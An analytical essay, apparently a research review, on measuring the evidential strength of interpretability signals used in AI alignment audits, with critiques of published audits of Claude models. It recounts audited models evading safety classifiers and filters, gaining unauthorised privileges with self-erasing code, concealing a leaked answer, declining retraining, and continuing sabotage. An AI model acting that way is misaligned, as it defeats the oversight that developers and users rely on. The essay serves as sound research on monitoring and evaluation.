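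The stricter view suits internal features better. A fingerprint examiner's experience is useful if blind tests with known answers have shown how often the examiner is right. Nobody can have comparable experience of recognising strategic deception from activations without confirmed cases of it. An auditor's impression that a feature's activation looks suspicious can justify a closer look, but it can't replace a false alarm rate.

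### Whether the evidence must end in behaviour

Even a well-measured ratio may not persuade the people who have to act on it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues this about drastic responses, such as withdrawing a model from use. It describes a hypothetical tool that accurately reports what a model expects to happen. The tool indicates that an action would have terrible consequences and is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. The post predicts that this would not trigger a strong response, even with strong evidence that the tool worked. It makes the same prediction for a deception probe that fires more often when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape.

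According to the post, internal evidence still has uses. A feature can lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, though they must not search so hard that they would find such an input for any model. It can also help show whether an act of sabotage was deliberate. Developers who trust the evidence can tighten their own safeguards without convincing anyone else, and a company could commit in advance to act when a particular detector fires.

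One reply is that people often act on measurements they can't check for themselves. Doctors treat some patients who feel well but have an abnormal test result, and governments restricted CFCs largely because of atmospheric chemistry that few voters understood. But doctors trust such a test because other patients with the same result became ill. The feature would need a similar record of firing before harmful behaviour that people could recognise. Redwood Research says that malign reasoning read from a model's activations could be enough evidence if it also predicted what the model did. The remaining disagreement is about models whose harmful actions are too subtle for anyone to recognise, for which no such record could exist.

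Another reply is that behavioural evidence may not persuade people either. Someone determined not to act can dismiss a staged test as unrealistic as easily as they can dismiss a probe. The post itself says that solid behavioural evidence won't necessarily be enough. This reply seems right, but it gives no reason to expect internal evidence to be more persuasive.

The argument is mainly a prediction about how people will react, with no historical cases offered in support. The formula for setting the bar supports a similar conclusion without relying on such a prediction. Withdrawing a useful model does a lot of harm if the alarm is false, so F is large and the bar is high, perhaps a ratio in the thousands where deception is rare. No deception probe has a measured ratio of that size for strategic deception. The same firing can easily justify rereading a transcript, because that takes little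 effort.

Making a finding easier to understand is not enough to solve the problem. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), people making high-stakes decisions need explanations that fit the concepts they already use, such as the scores doctors use to grade organ failure. The label "strategic manipulation" fits everyday concepts very well, so it is persuasive whether or not it is correct.

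### Stating what a finding supports

Several proposals aim to stop researchers from claiming more than they have shown. One is an *evidence profile*, which lists separately how well a feature detects the property, whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour, and whether near cases and rival explanations have been tested. It ends with the strongest claim that these results justify. Readers can then see if, for example, a feature has an excellent AUROC but has not been tested on fiction. However, researchers have no agreed test of specificity, so two profiles with the same entry for specificity may rest on very different work.

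Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* proposes a ladder of verdicts: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated and validated. The number behind each claim must justify it at the level at which it is stated. Researchers fail this test if they find that a component affects an output, name the component after its apparent job, and then write that the model performs that job, without collecting new evidence. The ladder also requires them to report how much of the test set fits their description. One study found that a component of GPT-2 suppressed copying in 76.9% of the cases tested, and called this its "main role". By the ladder's standard, it would be better to give the percentage and note that the other 23.1% remain unexplained.

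Evidence that ranks high on this ladder may not have a high likelihood ratio, since a feature that is necessary for a model to deceive may also activate on fiction.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Some test must be able to prove the claim wrong, the claim must hold up across repeated analyses and new kinds of input, and it must predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried. To show why prediction matters, they use the example of a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men. A neuron that fires on "doctor" might represent the profession or the gender, and the training data can't distinguish the two. The two interpretations make different predictions about a man who isn't a doctor, so testing that case would help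 distinguish them.

Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (built to decide through concepts that experts chose) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The researchers made these assessments themselves, and the "yes" for the reproducibility of probes looks generous, because Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of two training instructions explained most of the variation in how well their deception probes worked.

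Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measures reproducibility. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would give the same account. The study used GPT-2 small and a task in which the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Mahale took a standard tool for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and ran it with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a result, and a fixed program turned each result into a short statement.

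Two randomly chosen combinations of settings led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Mahale calls evidence *filable* if the most common statement accounts for a large enough share of the analyses, such as 80%. Here the share was 41.1%. Even with the most influential setting, the measure of performance, held fixed, 59.4% of pairs still led to different statements. The study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no statement, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

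An auditor could apply the same test to a feature. If the choices of layer, scoring method and cut-off allow 100 analyses, at least 80 would have to support the same conclusion about a transcript. Passing would show that the conclusion doesn't depend on one convenient choice, but it could still be false if all 100 analyses were measuring a response to fiction.

Readers also disagree about what words imply, which is a problem for standards that depend on wording. In the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, the share of claims judged to exceed their evidence ranged from 34% to 51%, depending on which of four language models did the judging. Agreement on the size of the gap between claim and evidence was only moderate. Numbers leave less room for disagreement, as long as readers are told what they measure.

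A good report would therefore name the property and the alternative, give the counts behind the likelihood ratio, and state the base rate and the decision that the result supports. If no base rate is defensible, the auditor can borrow a caution from the Forensic Science Regulator and explain that a firing's being more probable under deception doesn't make deception more likely than honesty. For the example feature, with the test counts used earlier, the auditor could write:

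> In tests on this version of the model, the feature fired in 40 of 50 transcripts known to be deceptive and in 5 of 500 honest transcripts of similar tasks. The feature is therefore about 80 times as likely to fire when the model is deceiving its user as when it is honest (95% interval 33 to 193). Assuming that 1 in 1,000 transcripts like this one is deceptive, the probability that this one is deceptive is about 7%. That justifies an investigation but not a finding that the model deceived anyone.

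## Thresholds in published audits of AI models

The sample statement about the example feature is based on counts of known cases. Anthropic published a cut-off for the features it monitored in Claude Mythos Preview, but no such counts. The cut-off still limits how strong the evidence from a flag can be.

### The 99th-percentile rule

Anthropic built contrasting examples for concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend). The researchers used the SAE features that matched these concepts, along with others they had noticed in individual transcripts. They periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged a transcript if any feature's highest value in it was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Another pipeline, built on Claude, sorted the flagged transcripts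 into groups, discarded the uninteresting groups and looked for concerning behaviour in the rest. People then read the most concerning groups.

If the monitored transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them, whatever it responds to. It follows that

probability after a flag = base rate × hit rate / 0.01

A hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so a flag can multiply the probability of a property by at most 100. Suppose that 1 transcript in 1,000 is manipulative:

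| Hit rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability of manipulation after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 111 | 10% |
| 50% | 53 | 5% |
| 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.1% |

The ratio can slightly exceed 100 because the manipulative transcripts take up part of the 1%, which leaves a false alarm rate of 0.9%. Readers can't tell from the percentile which row applies to the "strategic manipulation" feature, and in the bottom row a flag is not evidence of manipulation.

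The cap is lower for long transcripts, which give a feature more chances to reach a high value. If a coding session were 30 times as long as a typical calibration transcript, and its parts were independent, the feature would flag it by chance about 26% of the time, which would cap the ratio at about 4. Long sessions also give a model more opportunities to misbehave, so a feature that responded only to length could flag transcripts with misbehaviour more often than those without. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing transcripts of similar length, or by reading the same number of tokens from each.

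The published examples are hard to interpret because Anthropic filtered for notable behaviour in the later stages of the pipeline, so every example involves it. Suppose 0.5% of a million transcripts contain something notable, and a feature is unrelated to it. The feature will still flag 10,000 transcripts, and about 50 of them will be notable by chance, which is more than enough for a few case studies.

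Reading a random sample of *unflagged* transcripts would show whether the feature had done better than chance. If reviewers found notable behaviour in 5% of flagged transcripts and 0.5% of unflagged ones, the feature's hit rate would be about 9% and its likelihood ratio about 10. Reviewers wouldn't need access to the model's beliefs, because they would be judging what the model did.

Anthropic claims only that the episodes the pipeline flagged are case studies, and evidence that reading activations can help to monitor training. In one, the model decided that it could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it used the computer's application finder to run shell commands. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active. A developer would want to know about that episode whatever the features meant. But it is unclear how many such episodes the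 reviewers would have found by reading the same number of randomly chosen transcripts.

### Evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns

The best-known figures in the audit come from conversations in which an AI investigator put Claude Mythos Preview into invented situations. Anthropic removed transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned testing or monitoring. It then applied the verbalizer to the colon after "Assistant", just before each reply, because the model often stores information there about what it is going to write. A language model classified each of the verbalizer's descriptions by whether it expressed awareness of a test. There was no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and some form of awareness in 7.6%, usually not stated in words.

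The comparison group was 465 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using the model for coding. They contained about 2,700 turns, seven of which showed awareness. The ratio between the two rates is

0.076 / (7 / 2,700) ≈ 29

The denominator is based on only seven turns, so a 95% interval runs from about 14 to 61. That interval assumes the turns are independent, and it should be wider if several came from the same conversation.

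A ratio of 29 helps distinguish an audit from ordinary coding. Like the earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.6, it does not measure how strongly a description favours *belief*, because nobody knows how often the model suspected a test in either setting.

The two groups also differ in ways other than whether they are tests. All the real transcripts are coding sessions, but none of the four audit conversations that Anthropic presents in detail are. In one, the model must slip sponsored products into cooking advice without telling the user. In another, it works for a darknet shop that sells highly enriched uranium. The other two involve a credit union customer who may be suicidal and a meditator who asks the model whether it is conscious. Someone reading the uranium conversation would probably guess that it was a test, but real people do say the kinds of things the credit union customer says to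 chatbots. If the word "rubric" appeared as often in descriptions of real conversations with people in distress as it did in descriptions of this one, its appearance would not be evidence that the model had recognized the scenario as a test.

The rate also depends on the unit counted. Anthropic found unvoiced awareness in 7.6% of turns, 28.7% of conversations, and most complete investigations, each of which can contain several conversations. Some investigations end with a debriefing that openly discusses evaluation, which may explain part of the increase. In the coding sessions, the seven turns came from at most seven of the 465 transcripts, or 1.5%, so the 28.7% rate is at least 19 times as high. Comparing most investigations with 0.3% of turns would make the difference look much larger than it is.

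### Agreement between two instruments

Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without a statement such as "this is a test". The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer-based judgments. Anthropic still had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged. It chose its four examples from those that the verbalizer flagged and the probe ranked in its top 5%.

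Four examples can't show that the methods agree more often than chance. If the verbalizer flagged 760 of 10,000 turns, about 38 of those would fall in the top 5% of the probe's scores even if the scores were random. Readers would need to know what share of all the verbalizer's flagged turns fell in that top 5%. If the share were 20%, the probe would be picking out flagged turns four times as often as chance but still missing most of them.

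Anthropic's general policy is to treat a concept that keeps appearing in the verbalizer's descriptions, especially across several tokens, as "solid evidence" that the model's activations represent that concept, though it acknowledges that the tool invents details. The rule is sensible because researchers who validated the tool found that recurring claims were more often true. But it only covers representation, and a model can represent a concept without believing or intending anything.

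However, "consistently" isn't defined numerically, and descriptions of neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Five independent mentions, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 243, but the combined ratio would be only 3 if one phrase in the transcript had caused all five. Researchers could check for this by deleting the phrase and running the verbalizer again.

### Guilt without a rule

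In one flagged episode, Claude Mythos Preview had to delete files as part of a code change. Because of a bug, the training environment had not given it the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered emptying them.

Anthropic considers the solution valid, but worries that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally wrong to break. This concern depends almost entirely on the feature, because the workaround was harmless, nobody had told the model not to empty files, and the missing tool was an accident. If the label is wrong and the feature responds to failure or apology in general, or to any improvised substitute for a missing tool, there is no such concern.

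The episode also can't count as a hit for a detector of rule-breaking, because the model broke no explicit rule. There is also no ground truth for whether the model *thought* it was doing wrong. Researchers could rerun the task with a message saying that emptying the files is fine. A feature for guilt should then become less active, while a feature for improvised solutions should not change. They could also give the model a task that explicitly asks it to empty files.

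Repairing the environment was worthwhile in any case, and the decision needed little evidence because supplying the missing tool does no harm if the feature is mislabelled. Reporting that a model felt, or represented, guilt about its own action requires much stronger evidence.

### The blocked permissions flag

In the second episode, during a coding session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous option into a script. The option's name included the words "dangerously" and "skip permissions". The model agreed with the classifier, but then planned to omit the option, leave a place to insert it, and tell the user in a comment to supply it at launch. The classifier blocked this too, and the model wrote a clean script.

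A "policy violation" feature fired when the model first tried to write the option and again when it accepted the block. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model recognised that the action was not allowed. The second firing adds little evidence, because the model had just written that the action was not allowed. The first firing came before the block, so it could provide new evidence, but a feature that responds to alarming words might fire on the option's name. A script containing a harmless option with a similar name would be a good control.

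While the model was writing the workaround, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text mentioned none of these. But the verbalizer's output described the task as legitimately requiring this approach, and leaving the option to the user as the right decision. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

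That conclusion is better supported than a claim of guilty knowledge would be. If evasion features fire equally whether or not the model thinks its evasion is justified, their likelihood ratio for guilty knowledge is 1, however strongly they fire. The verbalizer's description favours the innocent explanation, but the description may be made up, or it may accurately describe an excuse. A useful test would be to have the model write the same comment in a session where no classifier had intervened. If the evasion features still fired, they would be responding to something in the comment itself.

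Features related to strategic manipulation also fired outside the search for grading criteria. In one session, an early version of the model used a method it called "sneaky". It injected code into a configuration file to gain privileges it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. Its comment gave a technically plausible reason, to keep later file comparisons clean. Manipulation features fired during the clean-up. They also fired in the database episode described earlier, when the model widened its confidence interval so that the leaked answer would look, in its own words, "tight but not implausibly tight".

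In both cases, most of the evidence of concealment comes from the visible text. Such cases are useful for measuring the feature's hit rate because researchers can label them without relying on the feature. But two cases are far too few, and researchers would have to find more without using the feature. The resulting hit rate might also not apply to concealment that the model never puts into words.

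### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Anthropic had used internal features in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and it changed its methods considerably over the next five months:

| Model | How Anthropic used internal signals | Cut-off stated for flagging training transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | SAE features and an early verbalizer in case studies; test-awareness features on training transcripts | None |
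| Mythos Preview, April | SAE features on periodic samples of training transcripts | 99th percentile of a calibration set |
| Mythos 5, June | Probes on every transcript for most of post-training | None; reviewers took the "top-flagged" transcripts |
| Opus 5, July | A verbalizer on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged | None; no internal signal did the flagging |

The Opus 4.6 audit contains an unusually clear case of deception features suggesting the wrong explanation. A tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user. They drew an attribution graph, which traces how features inside the model contributed to an output. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 92" came from the tool's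 result and competed with a feature for "ends in 91", which came from the answer the model had calculated while reading the question. The second feature had the stronger influence, so the model reported 491.

On this account, the model did not insert 491 to mislead anyone. But the deception features were active after it gave the answer, and the verbalizer also associated the answer with deception. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?". Anthropic concludes that the model later recognised the discrepancy and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading.

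The invented replies are decent evidence that the model represented an inconsistency, but a user might also question an honest mistake. More generally, a feature that fires after a false statement cannot have caused it, so auditors need further evidence to connect such a firing to intent. The feature's maximum activation over a transcript doesn't show when it fired.

Anthropic used timing in another Opus 4.6 case, in which the model refused to help a researcher make safety tests more realistic. Features for harmful and deceptive behaviour fired on the researcher's request before the model had written anything, so Anthropic interpreted them as the model's view of the request, which seems right. It also considered whether the model's odd justification, that the work would undermine safety evaluations, was a cover story. It saw no concerning features for concealment or false excuses beyond those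 already active on the request, and treated this as evidence against a cover story. The strength of that evidence depends on how often those features fire on known false excuses, which Anthropic does not report.

The Opus 4.6 audit also gives one of the few published figures for how often a feature fired in training. One class of test-awareness features fired "for non-spurious reasons" on about 1 transcript in 1,000, and the model's output in those transcripts usually stated the suspicion explicitly. Readers would also need the number of spurious firings to calculate what share were genuine. For example, if the features had fired on 1% of transcripts in total, about nine in ten of those firings would have been spurious.

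### Wider coverage and more caution in Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. For this model, Anthropic replaced the SAE features with trained probes and ran them on far more transcripts. Wider coverage makes the monitor less likely to miss a rare episode, but it does not make any single flag stronger evidence.

These flags are better treated as leads. For example, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model had found the finished solution to its task in the project's history and used it without telling the user. The transcript was worth finding, although "feeling bored" was a poor description of what had happened.

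Anthropic then gave a Claude-based investigator a verbalizer and told it to look for places where the model's internal representations did not match the model's stated reasoning. An investigator with these instructions will find some mismatches by chance. If the verbalizer wrongly described a hidden motive at 0.1% of tokens, a 5,000-token transcript would contain about five false descriptions. Anthropic says it does not treat the descriptions as reliable readouts of the model's thoughts, and that by themselves they show only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts. This is more cautious than the "solid evidence" of two months earlier, although both statements fit the view that the descriptions are evidence of representation.

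Some individual findings are nevertheless worded strongly. Anthropic titles one "Knowingly bypassing a no-internet rule". In it, the model split a web address into fragments after a filter had rejected the address. The verbalizer's output described this as a trick to bypass the filter. An engineer reading the command would probably say the same, so most of the support for "knowingly" comes from the model's behavior.

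In another conversation, the model calmly declined to consent to retraining and said it would not sabotage anything, while the verbalizer described it as "weighing sabotage". Anthropic cautions against reading this as the model's real attitude, because the conversation was about autonomy and retraining and the description may reflect that topic. It is reasonable to treat the two cases differently, since the model's action supports the description in the first and its reply contradicts it in the second. But a model hiding a plan for sabotage would also deny having one, so this kind of description is weakest in the cases where an auditor would most want to rely on it.

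Anthropic's earlier audit had not tested whether unvoiced thoughts about a grader affected what the model wrote. Anthropic tested this on a related version of Mythos 5 by suppressing directions for grader awareness in coding tasks. The model then did less of three things that graders seemed to reward, such as announcing that it had followed instructions, and its reward for behaviour fell. The effects were mostly on presentation. Anthropic used only one control direction, again built from two neutral sentences, so it is unclear how often suppressing an unrelated direction would have a similar effect.

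### Three measures that barely agree

The measurement of evaluation awareness improved in Mythos 5 as well. Anthropic sampled 300 tokens from the model's side of each transcript, which prevents long transcripts from reaching higher maximums merely because they are long. It compared three measures:

- The average of three probe scores, each expressed as a distance from the typical score in real coding sessions.
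- The share of the 300 tokens at which the verbalizer's description suggested awareness of a test.
- The probability of a test that the model itself gave when Anthropic asked it afterwards.

All three measures were higher for audits than for real use, and higher for scenarios that a judge found more suspicious. They differed most on audits based on real coding sessions. Probe scores for these audits were about the same as for real use, but the verbalizer and the model's own answers indicated much more awareness. Correlations between the measures were positive but small.

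Anthropic suggests that there may be several kinds of evaluation awareness, or that some of the measures are noisy or biased. Measurement error would be a serious problem. If two of the measures assess the same kind of awareness and their errors are independent, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with that awareness. If that product is 0.2, at least one measure has a correlation of no more than √0.2, or about 0.45, with the model's awareness, and accounts for at most a fifth of the variation in it. If the errors are positively correlated, for example because both measures respond to text that looks staged, the measures could be even less accurate.

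The agreement with the suspiciousness ratings is not conclusive, because suspicious scenarios also contain more unusual text. A scenario in which the model finds a note from an earlier copy of itself about escaping its sandbox would stand out on almost any measure. Anthropic also points out that it has no real transcripts with comparably high stakes, so it can't tell whether the model would be equally suspicious if such a situation really occurred.

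### Explaining motives in Opus 5

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used internal features to flag transcripts, and reviewers then examined the behaviour. It reversed this order for Claude Opus 5. Behavioural monitoring flagged transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, and a Claude-based investigator then used the verbalizer to examine the motives. Anthropic lists six recurring themes, including thoughts about a grader, awareness that an action is destructive, and awareness of inventing facts, but does not report how often each occurred.

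With this design, the strength of the evidence depends on how much a description favours one motive over another, given the behaviour. In one task, the model noticed that it might be counting a receipt twice and wrote that it would mention the overlap. The verbalizer produced "maybe the grader is lenient", and the final report omitted the overlap. Thoughts of a lenient grader would explain the omission, but so would forgetting. To measure the likelihood ratio, researchers would have to know how often such descriptions appear when a model forgets to mention something, and they can't get that figure from the flagged transcripts without independent labels.

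In another episode, a policy had blocked the model from deleting rows in a database. The model considered asking the user to delete them, then used a workaround. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had approved, although no approval appeared in the transcript. A model that wrongly thinks it has permission needs a different remedy from one that ignores a refusal. To test the descriptions, researchers could insert an explicit refusal just before the decision. If the descriptions still mentioned approval, the verbalizer would probably be inventing it, or the model would be unusually confused.

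Anthropic gives a third interpretation that depends on grammar. When the model wrote notes for its future sessions, the verbalizer's output included "self-preservation", but as a third-person description and not as a wish to survive, so Anthropic does not regard it as concerning. The style is weak evidence by itself, because the verbalizer was trained partly on another model's summaries. It is still some evidence, because the verbalizer for Mythos 5 sometimes wrote in the first person, as in "I'm tired".

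### Verbal grades of evidence

Across these audits, Anthropic mostly expresses the strength of internal evidence in words:

| Wording | What it describes | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "corroborates" | The verbalizer and the deception features both associate the answer 491 with deception | Opus 4.6 |
| "solid evidence" | The activations represent a concept that the verbalizer keeps mentioning | Mythos Preview |
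| "greater confidence" | The model was aware of a test in transcripts that both the probe and the verbalizer flagged | Mythos Preview |
| "inclined to trust" | Descriptions of thoughts about a grader that no SAE feature confirmed | Mythos Preview |
| "suggestive" | A gap between a calm reply and descriptions of sabotage | Mythos 5 |

These phrases aren't tied to a defined scale, so readers can't tell whether "solid" is stronger than "corroborates", or whether either means a likelihood ratio of 3 or 300. Forensic laboratories that use verbal grades publish the range of likelihood ratios for each grade. Anthropic could not simply copy such a scale, because it has not measured the ratios, but it could say which claims rest on measured rates and which rest on a researcher's judgment, as the British forensic guidance requires.

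### Evidence and criticism from outside Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 for willingness to sabotage safety research, and Anthropic published the institute's findings word for word. The institute bases its conclusions on the model's behaviour and written reasoning, and sets no threshold for any internal feature. It reports counts, which make the results easier to interpret: when it started the model partway through an act of sabotage, the model actively continued in 2 of 1,482 samples, which puts the rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence.

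Opus 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 9.8% of samples from the institute's main evaluation. But when the institute showed it pairs of transcripts and asked which was real, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. The model may therefore have suspected a test without saying so in many of the other 90.2% of samples, or in none. The institute says it cannot be confident that good behaviour in its tests represents behaviour in real use, partly because some evidence suggests that models can act on awareness they do not voice. An internal measure with a known hit rate would be very useful for estimating how often the model silently suspected a test.

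Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind doubt that anyone has suitable examples for validating a detector of strategic deception. If they are right, a developer can choose a percentile threshold for such a detector but cannot yet convert it into a likelihood ratio. This is less of a problem for narrower properties, such as getting around a filter, because the model's actions can be used to label examples.

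Aranguri and Bloom, in research published by the interpretability company Goodfire, found that one of the directions Anthropic uses to suppress evaluation awareness may also change how conversational and friendly the model is. The direction comes from a single pair of prompts, one about a simulated test and the other about an ordinary conversation, so it could easily reflect a difference in conversational tone as well as in evaluation awareness. Anthropic replies that its own experiments support this finding. It thinks some mixing of concepts is unavoidable and tries to deal with it by comparing several directions.

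That comparison did not produce a consistent answer for Mythos 5. Of the three directions, only the one built from prompts about behaving differently when observed clearly reduced talk of tests and increased misaligned behaviour. The direction that Aranguri and Bloom had criticised had no effect beyond the noise in the controls. Anthropic used five control directions, so even an effect larger than all five would occur by chance one time in six. Anthropic also reports that the controls' effects on misaligned behaviour were "comparable or smaller" than those of the most effective direction, which makes it harder to attribute that direction's effect to evaluation awareness.

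### Claude models as judges

Another objection is that nearly every instrument in these audits is a Claude model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained the verbalizer from an earlier version of the same model and used a Claude-based pipeline to judge which flagged transcripts were uninteresting. Mythos Preview was also one of the two models that ran and scored the behavioural audits. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used a Claude model to judge whether descriptions showed awareness of a grader, and gave it a summary of the training environment that provided some information about which answer to expect.

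Models with similar training may make similar mistakes. If Claude models tend to treat contrived scenarios as safety tests, the verbalizer may mention a test when the audited model did not represent one, and the judge may accept the description. Their agreement would then be weak evidence about the audited model.

Anthropic could reply that the researchers who validated the verbalizer agreed with nearly all of the judge's decisions that they checked by hand. This is good evidence that the judge can tell whether a description expresses awareness, but not that the description is true. Anthropic also tests whether Claude favours its own work when it acts as a judge, but a judge could pass that test and still share the audited model's blind spots. Testing by the UK AI Security Institute adds independent evidence, but only about behaviour.

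Human review is the strongest safeguard, but in the Mythos Preview audit it came last, so nobody would have read a group of transcripts that the Claude-based pipeline wrongly discarded as fiction. Anthropic could measure this error by having people read a random sample of the discarded transcripts. If they read 300 and found nothing concerning, Anthropic could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the discards were mistakes. Anthropic could also have another developer's model sort the same flagged transcripts, and have people read the ones on which the two models disagreed.
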